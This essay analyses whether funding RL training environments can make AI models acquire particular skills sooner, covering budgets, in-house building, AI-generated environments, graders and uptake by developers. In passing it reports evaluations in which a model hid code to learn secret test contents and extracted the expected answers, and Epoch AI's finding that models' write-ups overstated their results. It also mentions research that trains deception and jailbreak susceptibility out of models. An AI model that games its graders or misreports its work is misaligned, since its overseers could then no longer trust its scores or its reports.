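The first row might resemble general coding at a developer with a $1 billion budget. The last might resemble a specialised part of safety research to which the developer has assigned one or two people. The same $10 million is a thousand times larger relative to existing work in the last row than in the first. For a project meant to change which skills models acquire first, comparing its budget with existing work on the skill is more useful than comparing it with total spending.

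A large percentage increase in spending still doesn't guarantee many months gained. A model won't learn fifty times as much from fifty times as many tasks if the tasks resemble each other or if it already passes most of them. Current spending on a skill can also be a poor guide to what would happen without the funder. It may be low because the developer plans to start next quarter, because its own staff can build what it needs without paying a supplier's margin, or because AI systems can generate adequate tasks for almost nothing. Each of these would make s short in the months-gained calculation.

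A funder should therefore look for evidence that spending will stay low. It could ask suppliers whether developers have requested tasks for the skill, and ask developers' researchers what they would build if no outside version existed. The answers would be imperfect, because suppliers keep their customers' plans confidential and researchers may not know what another team is doing. But an answer such as "we have wanted this for a year and nobody has time to build it" would be better evidence about s than any estimate of the whole market.

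A free environment may not persuade a developer that has little interest in the skill, because the developer must still pay for compute. If compute costs $2,400 per task, getting a $200 task for free saves only 8% of the combined cost of $2,600, while getting a $2,000 task for free saves 45%. If compute costs only $10 per task, the developer saves at least 95% in both cases. How much a free environment reduces the cost of training therefore depends heavily on which compute estimate is right and on what the tasks would have cost to buy. These figures leave out the time the developer's staff would spend checking the tasks and connecting them to its training system.

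Several developers can use the same donated tasks, an advantage over one developer's private spending. If five developers each trained on all 5,000 of the expensive tasks, the funder would still pay only $10 million, and at Mechanize's rate the developers would together use $60 million of compute. The total effect could therefore be larger than a comparison with one company's budget suggests, if all five wanted the tasks.

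Each developer would still decide how many attempts to allow, how often to repeat a task and what else to train on at the same time. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists three measures that would help the public follow AI development, one of which is the allocation of compute. The part relevant to an outside funder is the compute spent on its own tasks. A developer that accepted all 50,000 tasks but trained on only 500 would have used 1% of them. If the funder can't get a commitment on compute, it may do better to offer a few hundred tasks first and pay for the rest once a developer has trained on those.

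## What developers and their suppliers would build anyway

A large developer can afford almost any environment it wants, so the number of months until a substitute arrives, s, depends mainly on whether anyone decides to build one. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed, very tentatively, that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality environment of a new kind. Filling it with hundreds of good tasks takes longer. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another founder said this difficulty was the only thing limiting their company's revenue.

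We can split s into the wait before someone starts and the time the work takes. If a developer has already chosen the skill, the wait is over and s may be only a month or two. If nobody has thought of it, the wait could last years. If the developer has already trained on something equivalent, s is zero, although an outsider may have no way of knowing this.

### In-house teams

One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. They gave three reasons: a developer avoids paying a supplier's profit margin, it keeps its training priorities secret, and in some fields, such as AI research, its own staff are the experts. The last two reasons make s hard to estimate from outside, because developers are least likely to talk about the environments they are least likely to order from a supplier.

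Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* describes a team that builds environments for new fields and uses. Its members pick high-value tasks, design the scoring, manage outside suppliers and measure the effect on the model. The same people therefore buy and build environments, so an outside project would probably have to convince them that it offers something they couldn't easily make.

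Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), a job advert posted in June and updated in August, is for a team that designs coding tasks and graders. Anthropic was also hiring for teams working on fast code for AI chips, long and very realistic tasks, and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity job, *Research Engineer*, involves building environments for secure coding, repairing vulnerabilities and other defensive work, and adding them to the training of production models. Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* covers office work, where the company wants to train on real organisations' data and workflows.

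OpenAI's job posting *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* is for a similar job on the team that trains its agents. That team works on coding, computer use and long tasks, but also on factuality and calibrated reasoning, which means being no more confident than the evidence allows. Another posting, *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, is for an OpenAI team that works with synthetic environments.

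A job posting is evidence of a plan, which may change. But an opening on an existing team suggests that some of the team's environments are already in use, so the safest assumption for defensive cybersecurity at Anthropic is that s is close to zero for anything obvious.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) is a rare full account of what a developer trained on. The developer used 147 environments and built most of them itself, mainly in quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning, where its staff had experience. Its other in-house environments covered a wide range of simulations and office tasks, which it hoped would make the model more general. It also used many open-source environments, which needed significant work before the model could learn from them. Together the environments contained 2,201,439 tasks, of which the model trained on 30,509, or about 1.4%. A substitute can therefore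 exist for a long time before a model learns from it. In the months-gained calculation, s should run until a developer trains on the substitute, rather than until the substitute is published.

### Where commercial demand goes

Mathematics and coding came first. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other skills. Demand for coding remains high, and the tasks are becoming more like a programmer's job, with a project tracker and a code editor as well as a repository. Office work, such as filing expense reports, making slides and updating customer records, was the main growth area. Customers want longer tasks in both coding and office work, such as one where the model has to use several browser tabs and applications before it submits anything.

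Software companies can help build these environments. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and between OpenAI and the shopping and payments companies Shopify and Stripe. The terms aren't public, but Barber and Denain think the software companies probably often help make environments or tasks. Such a partnership would shorten s considerably, because the software already exists. Not every company wants to cooperate. Amazon sued Perplexity over a tool that shops on users' behalf, and it blocks most AI agents from its site.

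New suppliers are still entering the market. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for environments in July 2026, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). HUD's *Research Engineer (General)* mentions a marketplace where builders can sell to frontier developers. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the newsletter writer andersonbcdefg warns founders that the easy ideas are gone, since someone has already copied DoorDash, Amazon and the project tracker Linear. Builders will have to move on to things that nobody has tried, so a skill that no environment covers now may be covered later, provided a developer will pay for it.

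### Greenblatt's argument about the trend

Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI progress would jump once developers replaced their poor environments with good ones, as some people expected in 2025. He argued that developers had been improving their environments all along, and that these improvements already accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which can seem enormous to the people working on it, and progress would slow if those advances stopped. On this view, better environments would help sustain the trend rather than push progress above it.

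One objection is that developers had only just begun to take environments seriously. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would have to come from other work that was almost as useful, and that companies are always shifting effort like this. He accepted that progress would speed up if environments proved a far better use of resources than everything else, but he saw little public evidence for that.

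If he is right, one more supplier of general coding tasks has almost no effect on the overall pace, because without it the developer would have given the contract to a competitor or spent the money on something nearly as good. If a funder estimates r, the monthly rate of ordinary progress, from a benchmark's past trend, that rate already includes the effect of a steady flow of new environments. Adding the effect of a substitute from the same flow would count it twice.

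Greenblatt has since become more bullish, and in his 2026 post for Redwood Research he expected faster progress that year than in 2025. His main reasons were that recent models had exceeded his expectations, that developers were about to use much more training compute, and that better software around the models would help with very large tasks. A sudden improvement in environments wasn't among these reasons, so his new forecast doesn't undermine the 2025 argument.

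It applies much less well to the order in which skills arrive, because the same overall trend is compatible with many different mixes of skills. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress in April 2026. Three had accelerated, all of which focus on programming and mathematics, areas that developers have deliberately targeted. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL may not have focused on that kind of work. This evidence is weak because there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

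In a later post that supports the same conclusion, Greenblatt suspects that good judgement in a field comes mostly from RL in that field or from pretraining on text, and that it doesn't carry over well to other fields. He also thinks pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, a field without its own environments would fall behind, and a single well-chosen project might matter there even if it made no visible difference to AI progress in general. But developers also notice when a skill falls behind, and if customers complain, they will assign staff to improve it. For commercially valuable skills, the mix is therefore to some extent part of the trend as well.

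### Skills that sell, skills for research and skills with few buyers

Defensive cybersecurity reduces risk, but there is also commercial demand for it, as there is for fact-checking and many kinds of forecasting, at least when a business wants the answer. A funder should expect s to be short for skills like these. Some areas within them may still be neglected. For example, a developer that trains models to repair popular web software may have no training environments for the control systems of small water companies.

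AI developers also want some skills for their own use, including alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic lists automated alignment research among its current topics and has already built scored tasks for it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude had to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. According to the headline, the results then vanished in production.

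In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude tried to train ten faults out of models, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattery and obeying prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods could outperform ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise.

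Each of these experiments has a setting, an instruction and an automatic score, which is most of what a training environment needs. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has used them for RL, but it could do so quickly. An outside funder who paid for more tasks of the same kind might gain very little time.

Some parts of safety research, however, have no good score. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety projects, the biggest obstacle was the models' poor judgement. They made bad choices or rated results as good when they weren't, though they could still complete straightforward work that might take a person anywhere from a day to a few weeks. An environment that taught research judgement might have no substitute for a long time, but mainly because nobody knows how to grade such judgement, and the funder would have the same problem.

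Suppliers are also interested in AI research. In June 2026 HUD organised a weekend competition to build environments for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors.

Some skills have few paying users, such as spotting a new pathogen in sewage samples or helping two governments verify an agreement. OpenAI wants its researchers to learn from the ChatGPT and Codex product teams what users need, and to use that to improve the model. This will produce few requests for a skill that hardly anyone pays for. Even so, s may be shorter than it looks, because a company that wants variety might cover a neglected skill without caring much about it. One of the four goals of Anthropic's RL organisation is to make its environments comprehensive and diverse, according to a copy of another Anthropic posting, and the developer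 of Avalon-M1 built unusual environments to make its model more general.

In the earlier example of a skill that is 10 points short, the gain is zero if the substitute arrives by month 2, two months if it arrives in month 4, and three months if it arrives in month 12. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of skill | Substitute by month 2 | In month 4 | In month 12 | Average months gained |
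|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells well | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Useful for developers' own research | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Few paying users | 10% | 20% | 70% | 2.5 |

The middle row has high probabilities at both ends because outsiders can't tell whether the work has already been done. They might be able to find out by calling the right person.

These averages assume that uptake is certain. If the chance of uptake were 50% for the skill that sells and 10% for the one with few users, the expected gains would be 0.35 and 0.25 months respectively, and the ranking would reverse.

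### A map of public benchmarks

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* could be a starting point for finding neglected skills. The US Department of Labor divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 activities across them. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had an AI model match their questions to those activities. Mercor counts an activity as covered if at least five questions match. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 activities, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations have at least one covered activity. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on activities with little or no coverage.

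Among activities that AI could affect, the benchmarks are more likely to cover those in occupations with larger total wages. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. They test a lot of what lawyers do and almost nothing that legal secretaries or court clerks do, although AI could affect all of these jobs to a similar degree.

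Developers may already be training skills that appear as gaps on this map. Apart from Mercor's own tests, the list includes only benchmarks with publicly available tasks, whereas developers keep most of their training tasks private. Mercor also left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, so a skill could be missing because developers trained it successfully. It limited the number of benchmarks in each field and excluded those that ask models questions about work instead of having them do it. Mercor warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The company also sells training tasks, so large gaps are good for its business.

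The map also shows only existing occupations, so it misses some skills relevant to reducing risk, such as checking whether another AI system has sabotaged a piece of code. An empty tile is little more than a reason to investigate a skill.

### Checking one skill

Anyone looking for substitutes first needs a narrow definition of the skill. A search for "biosecurity" will turn up dozens of half-relevant projects, but a researcher at a developer could say whether anybody is working on "recognising an unfamiliar pathogen in sequencing data from sewage".

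Job postings are the easiest evidence to gather. A posting for that exact skill would suggest an s of months at most. Finding no posting is weaker evidence. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is working on the skill, and that a developer doing such work would mention it publicly 40% of the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance that a developer is working on it falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5%. That drop makes the search worthwhile, but it is too small to conclude that no developer is.

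Suppliers' catalogues also show which skills developers could train without outside builders. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* advertises simulated workplaces with tasks by experts and detailed scoring guides. If a supplier offers the skill, a developer could probably have a substitute as soon as it signed a contract. But a listing doesn't prove that anyone has bought it, and custom work for a single customer may never appear in a catalogue. Bounties show what someone wants and doesn't yet have, though a finished bounty on Prime Intellect's open hub is already a substitute. Prime Intellect's bounties have covered existing benchmarks, textbook questions, connections to outside software and AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible.

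System cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models, show which skills a developer can already measure. Developers can often turn a test into training tasks with little extra work. According to OpenAI's posting for environment builders, people in the same role created public benchmarks such as PaperBench, on reproducing AI research, and GDPval, on professional work. A new OpenAI benchmark for a skill therefore suggests that the company has people who could write training tasks for that skill. Scores in successive system cards also help estimate r.

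It is still necessary to ask developers directly. A developer asked vaguely whether it "cares about" pathogen detection will say yes, so it's better to ask when it last trained on such tasks, who is responsible for them, and what would have to happen before the team started making more. Each developer needs its own estimate of s. If the aim is for at least one public model to have the skill, the developer whose model would acquire it first without help matters most, and speeding up a slower developer may make no difference.

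After each answer, a funder can revise probabilities like those in the table above. If the revised probabilities imply almost no expected gain, the project should target something else.

### When a free environment releases money

Suppose a developer has set aside $2 million for pathogen tasks next quarter, and a funder then donates equivalent tasks. The developer accepts them, cancels its order and spends the $2 million on coding tasks. The model learns to recognise pathogens at most perhaps three months earlier, and the funder has in effect also paid for $2 million of extra coding tasks.

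Greenblatt's point about shifting effort also applies here. The money a free environment saves will go to the developer's next-best project, which is probably commercial. The extra coding practice will make little difference when the budget is large, but it's a poor result for a funder who wanted to change the order in which skills arrive, and a worse one if the next-best project teaches a skill that raises risk. Staff time can shift in the same way. If a free environment saves two engineers a month of work, they will spend it on another environment.

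The demand for compute can have the opposite effect. If the developer had no plans to train on pathogen tasks, it has no order to cancel, and training on the donated tasks uses computing time that would have gone to other skills. The training mix then changes by more than the donation alone. Whether a donation does this or only frees up money depends on the developer's plans, so a funder should ask what the team would stop doing if the environment arrived free. If the team would cancel an order for the same tasks, the funder could make its gift conditional on the developer keeping that order and buying different tasks for the same skill.

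## What AI-generated environments replace

AI systems can now write training environments with little human work, so a developer may not need its own engineers or a supplier to replace an outside-built environment. For some skills, this can reduce s, the number of months until a substitute arrives, to almost zero. For others, AI systems can build the software in which a model practises but can't reliably score what the model does in it.

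### How Agent World Model builds an environment

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, an automated pipeline for making environments. They gave it 100 popular domain names, and it produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. A language model, GPT-5, did the writing in this order:

1. It expands the names into descriptions of possible apps, such as an online shop. Filters keep the apps that store and change records, remove near-duplicates and limit the number from any one category.
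2. It writes ten tasks for each app. It leaves out logging in and anything that depends on clicking through pages, because the model in training will act through software tools instead.
3. It designs a database that can support all ten tasks and fills it with invented records. An average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.
4. It designs the tools for reading and changing the database, and then writes their code. The average is 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines. Some environments need more than 3,000 lines, which GPT-5 found hard to write without a design to follow.
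5. For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. A judging model reads this comparison together with a record of the attempt. The reward is 1 if the judge decides that the attempt completed the task, 0.1 if it completed part of it, and 0 otherwise.

The pipeline runs the code as GPT-5 writes it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and the faulty code and tries again, up to five times. The first attempt worked 88.3% of the time for the database, 88.2% for the records and 86.8% for the tool code. If the failures were independent, about two-thirds of environments would pass all three stages without a repair. Most errors needed only small edits.

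The GPT-5 fees were $57.09 per 100 samples. If each sample is one environment, that is about 57 cents per environment and $571 for the whole set. At the typical prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, human builders would charge between $2 million and $20 million for 10,000 tasks.

An environment that runs can still contain mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had two other models review 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, but these models judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete. Training on such tasks wastes compute. If 12% of the 10,000 tasks are impossible and training costs $10 per task, the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier, the waste would be $12,000, about 20 times the cost of generating the entire set. Checking the tasks can therefore be worth much more than it cost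 to generate them.

Many of the tasks may also be too easy by now. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, completed 62.6% of the full set, but only 31% of the hardest group. The frontier models of late 2026 probably pass many of the tasks too often to learn much from them.

### Costs and failures in other pipelines

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper pipeline than Agent World Model. It generated 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each. In these environments, an AI assistant handles jobs such as email and scheduling through simulated online services. The paper estimates that human-made environments cost 13,800 times as much, which implies about $1,060 each. That is within the usual price range for a task, so the comparison looks fair. However, most of the services already existed in a library, and the pipeline only had to write new tasks around them.

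Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOENV*, built small text games for an average of $4.12 each. Of 100 themes, 65 led to a game that ran, produced valid levels and passed a test of its scoring. For that test, a stronger and a weaker model both played the game. The team discarded the game if the weaker model consistently scored higher, since the scores were then probably close to random. This check is useful because nobody has to know the right way to play.

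A model wrote 75 of the AutoEnv themes alone, and people reviewed and edited the other 25 before generation began. Generation succeeded for 60% of the unreviewed themes and 80% of the reviewed ones, mainly because reviewers removed inconsistent rules that came from vague or repetitive descriptions. With only 25 reviewed themes, part of the difference could be chance. But correcting descriptions is much quicker than debugging a finished game.

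Generated websites fail more often if nobody checks them. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites for uses such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Before repairs, a site had 12.4 defects on average, and only 48.6% of its tasks could be completed. A page might look convincing but lack the button needed to finish an order, or show a price that contradicted the database.

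Simple automatic rules, such as checking for broken links, raised the share of tasks that could be completed to only 53.2%. The full method, which repeatedly checked each site with several AI checkers and repaired the defects in order of importance, raised the share to 94.8% and cut the defects to 3.3 per site. It took an average of 18 minutes per site, or 150 hours for all 500, and machines can do this work in parallel. A developer with a good checking process can therefore turn a poor set of generated environments into a usable one within days.

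*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the difficulty. It starts from existing tasks in which a model works at a terminal, and measures how often the current model passes each one. It then makes the task harder, easier or just different, aiming for a pass rate near 50%. A new task counts only if its reference solution earns full marks under its tests. To get 100 such tasks, each of the four methods compared had to build between 194 and 210, so about half failed. This took 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens, which would cost $34 to $43 at the $15 per million that Mechanize assumed in its estimate of training costs, so the expense of discarding half the tasks is no obstacle.

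Most of these checks concern whether an environment works. Li, Jin and colleagues conclude in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) that methods for checking correctness are well established, while diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world have received too little research. A funder can't judge from a low price for 1,000 working environments how much a frontier model could learn from them.

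### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek was already using generated environments for V3.2, its late-2025 model. An AI agent collected data from the internet, wrote tools for using it, and wrote an easy task with a solution and a checking program. It then made the task harder step by step, adding tools as needed. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. One of them asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find, but a short program can check it. The 4,417 tasks made up only about 5% of the agent tasks that DeepSeek listed for V3.2. The rest covered coding, search and data analysis, mostly with real tools.

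For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) divided the work among several agents. To make a coding task, one agent decides whether a public software project can run in an isolated container and whether a program could check the result. It then picks a starting point and designs the tests. A second agent installs the software, writes the instruction and removes anything that would reveal the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts to find factual errors, tests that don't match the instruction, and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through inspection again.

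DeepSeek also trained the model itself to construct tasks, rewarding it for tasks that were difficult and free of serious errors. The company described the model's ability to do this as "far from perfect". But it made no fundamental changes to its training methods, and it attributed essentially all of the improvement from post-training to the larger and better supply of generated tasks and environments.

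For office and business work, DeepSeek's employees and partners volunteered records of their sessions with the model, including its failures. The pipeline imitated the software they had used and turned the failures into tasks. This method competes seriously with outside environments for any skill that users already exercise with the model, because each recorded failure can become a training task without anyone deciding to fund it. It doesn't cover skills that no user has tried, because there are no records of them.

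Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 software tasks in more than nine programming languages. To make them, Alibaba's pipeline adds a bug to a working project and writes a matching bug report. It keeps the bug only if existing tests fail with it and pass again once it is removed. Alibaba's set of environments built from real repairs is almost the same size, and the two sets may overlap, so adding them together could count some tasks twice. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, said it trained its M2.5 model in more than 200,000 environments.

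All of these developers release their models' weights, and they publish far more about their environments than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. Job postings are still the best public evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's environments. The leading companies have more money and at least as much reason to automate this work, so a funder should assume that they can generate anything DeepSeek can. How much they generate, and for which skills, is unknown.

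### Greenblatt's three-year guess

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt forecast when AI systems would build good environments mostly by themselves, with people offering suggestions. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new kind of environment, and reasoned that a model would need to complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80% success rate. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", or the second half of 2028. He also expected AI systems to help substantially long before then, and saw no reason for a sudden jump.

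Less than half of that time has passed, and the forecast already looks too slow for familiar kinds of environment. DeepSeek's agents now produce, inspect and repair coding tasks in batches. For new kinds of environment, the forecast could still be about right. People designed the pipelines described above, chose their inputs and decided what the graders should reward. Nobody has published a case in which a model was given the name of a neglected skill and produced a good environment of a new kind.

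Greenblatt's measure, the length of task a model can complete, has become hard to interpret. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts at cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also gives reason for caution, since it tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. A model below that standard can still build thousands of environments if a program catches its mistakes, but it needs closer supervision when no such program exists.

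Epoch AI's October 2026 test covered a harder part of the work, inventing a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task. Models had to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the technique.

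Owen and Bye list creating datasets among the things AI can already do, and generating another thousand apps is that kind of work. Finding a way to grade research judgement seems closer to inventing a technique. The test therefore gives some reason to think developers can hand over producing tasks to AI well before they can hand over designing new graders. However, it covered only one technique, and a new grader might be easier to invent.

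### Once models have the skill

andersonbcdefg's newsletter post on environment startups argues that an environment's value falls towards zero once models have the skill it teaches, because those models can then supply unlimited cheap data. The work of the low-paid people who wrote and ranked chatbot answers lost its value in the same way. In 2023, studies began to find that language models were better than these workers at various text-labelling tasks. Developers turned to software engineers and PhDs at $50 to $200 an hour, and the post predicts that developers will drop these specialists too once models have nothing left to learn from them.

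An environment that later becomes worthless is a serious problem for a startup, which also needs customers next year. A funder who only wants the skill to arrive sooner can accept this, because the months already gained are not lost.

The argument also leaves open how the first model acquires the skill, since no model can supply the cheap data until one has it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 both to write environments and to judge the attempts of much smaller Qwen models. A developer behind the frontier can often do the same with a stronger public model, so it may find a substitute for outside-built environments soon after a competitor's model has the skill. The leading developer has no stronger model to use, which is another reason for a funder to concentrate on the developer whose model is likely to acquire the skill first.

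The tasks also lose their value before the grader does. As the model improves, the old tasks become too easy, but a developer with a good grader can generate new ones. Even a model that succeeds only once in 50 attempts can produce examples for training, as long as the grader can identify the successes.

### What generation doesn't yet supply

Good graders are scarce even for software. Qwen Team filtered out checks that didn't really test the code, and also had to train a separate model to build environments properly. Newer models also look for weaknesses in the grader when they attempt tasks, so a grader that was good enough for last year's models may not be good enough for them. In one of METR's evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

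Most pipelines use a judging model when a program can't determine whether an attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues did so because strict programs sometimes mark a correct attempt as failed, for instance after a tool times out. They tested the judges' consistency by having three models judge the same 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 was inconsistent on about 9% of the attempts, and an open Qwen model on about 24%. These judges had a record of exactly how the database had changed. A judge deciding whether an experiment was worth running has no comparable evidence, and it could be consistent and still wrong. ClawEnvKit limits the judging model to 55% of the score, which still allows it to outweigh all the programmed checks combined.

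Wide use of judging models therefore doesn't mean that developers have solved how to grade skills such as research judgement. An outside team could contribute by having several experts independently grade the same attempts and measuring how often a judging model agrees with them. This would also show whether the experts agree with each other, which is worth knowing before anyone pays for 10,000 tasks.

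Private expert knowledge is also in short supply. A model can simulate a water company's control room from public manuals, but it may not know which alarms the operators have learned to ignore. DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. This is only weak evidence that environments are the problem, because a smaller model may remember fewer facts. DeepSeek's use of its employees' and partners' sessions is better evidence, because it shows that a developer that is very good at generating environments still wants records of real work. A funder can pay for such records in fields where the developer has no users.

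Generated environments also lack real outcomes. The customers, patients and prices in a generated database are invented, so a model that does well with them may have learned only GPT-5's version of a shop or a hospital. Nor can a pipeline generate the result of an experiment that nobody has run. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists the need for data from real-world experiments among the things that could slow AI progress even if agents become more creative and show better judgement.

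Builders can sometimes get around this. For forecasting, they can use questions about events that have already happened, as long as the model hasn't read the answers. For detecting pathogens, they could plant traces of an artificial pathogen in real sequencing data from sewage, so that the background is real and the right answer is known. AI systems could do nearly all the programming, but someone would first have to persuade the laboratories to share their data. That could take much longer than building the environment, and a developer that started later would face the same delay.

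### Faster building on both sides

Generating environments with AI systems shortens s, but it also lets the outside team finish sooner. Which effect is larger depends on when the developer would have started. In the earlier example, a skill is 10 points short and improves by 2 points a month, and an environment adds 6 points. Suppose the outside team starts now, and it and the developer would each need four months to build the environment by hand or half a month with AI systems.

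| Developer would start after | Months gained if both build by hand | Months gained if both use AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 |
| 3 months | 1 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 1 | 3 |

If the outside environment is built by hand, it arrives in month 4, only one month before the model would have gained the skill through ordinary progress. If AI systems build it, it arrives early enough for the skill to reach its useful level in month 2. This triples the gain if the developer had no plans to build its own version in the next year. The gain disappears if the developer would have started after a month, because its own version would now also be ready in time for the skill to reach that level in month 2. AI generation therefore makes it even more important to choose a skill that developers are neglecting for reasons other than the cost of building.

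One reason might be that checking the tasks requires people the developer doesn't employ. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each generated task. Each task would cost about $25, almost all of it for the expert's time, which is between an eighth and an eightieth of the typical price. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 400,000 tasks. But training on all of them would cost a developer $4 million in compute at $10 per task, or $960 million at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task. A funder would do better to buy far fewer tasks and spend much more on checking each one.

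A small team can also let the developer produce most of the tasks. Alibaba made its 800,000 tasks partly by extending other groups' published collections, which already included working projects and tests. A developer could similarly expand a few hundred expert-written tasks with dependable graders into a much larger set.

Wu and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of each task to the pass rate of the model they were training. An outside team can't measure that rate for a model that isn't public, but if it hands over its generator along with the tasks, the developer can make them harder or easier itself.

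## Whether developers train on outside work

A developer may receive a set of tasks, or the generator that produces them, and never train on the tasks. The months-gained calculation accounts for this with u, the chance that a frontier developer trains on the environment at meaningful scale. Developers don't publish how many of the outside environments they look at they end up training on, so a funder has to estimate u by combining smaller guesses.

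Someone at the developer has to test the environment, the environment has to pass, and a team has to use a meaningful amount of compute on it while training a model that people will use. Multiplying the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, gives u. With chances of 50%, 40% and 60%, u is 12%. Guessing the chances separately shows where effort would help. For example, if the developer promises to test the environment, the 50% becomes 100% and u doubles to 24%.

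Offering an environment to more developers may help less than it seems, because developers reject environments for much the same faults. If three developers each had a 12% chance of training on it and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 32%. If all three would reach the same decision, the chance would stay at 12%.

Multiplying an average u by an average number of months gained can also mislead. Suppose a funder thinks a developer is equally likely to want the skill or not. If the developer wants it, the chance of uptake is 60%, but uptake gains only half a month because the developer would soon have built its own version. If the developer doesn't want it, the chance is 10% and uptake gains three months. The expected gain is 0.3 months in both cases, but multiplying the averages, 35% and 1.75 months, gives about 0.6 months, twice the correct figure.

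### Routes into a training run

| Route | Control over use | Reach | What the funder can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive sale | Most, if the contract sets conditions | One developer | Whatever the buyer agrees to report |
| Sale to several developers | Some, through standard terms | Every developer that buys | Orders and repeat orders |
| Free release on an open hub | Almost none | Anyone | Downloads, and any use that developers disclose |
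| Public benchmark | None over training, some over scoring | Every developer that wants a good score | Published scores |

An exclusive sale costs several times as much as an ordinary one and doesn't improve other developers' models, but the buyer may help to shape the work. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, explains in Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, that developers and suppliers design some datasets together for one customer, while other datasets go to several. A developer whose staff helped design a dataset is much more likely to use it. It is also more likely to have wanted the skill anyway, which shortens s.

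Sean Cai, who writes about the market for training data, reports in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that some developers have their own environments and ask suppliers only for packaged tasks, graders and recorded reasoning that fit their specification. A funder who pays for a complete copy of some security software could find that the developer has no way to use it, so it's worth asking about the format before building anything.

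Repeat orders and sales to several developers are the best available signs of use. Huxiu reports that a developer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying them, and that a supplier can hardly sell it the same material twice, so a customer that comes back for new material probably found the last batch useful. Small teams have a chance to sell to developers because developers don't trust any one supplier to maintain quality at volume. In the conference talk *State of Data*, Cai (2026) puts the number of suppliers per developer at 20 to 30. A new team would compete with all of them for the attention of the people who test environments.

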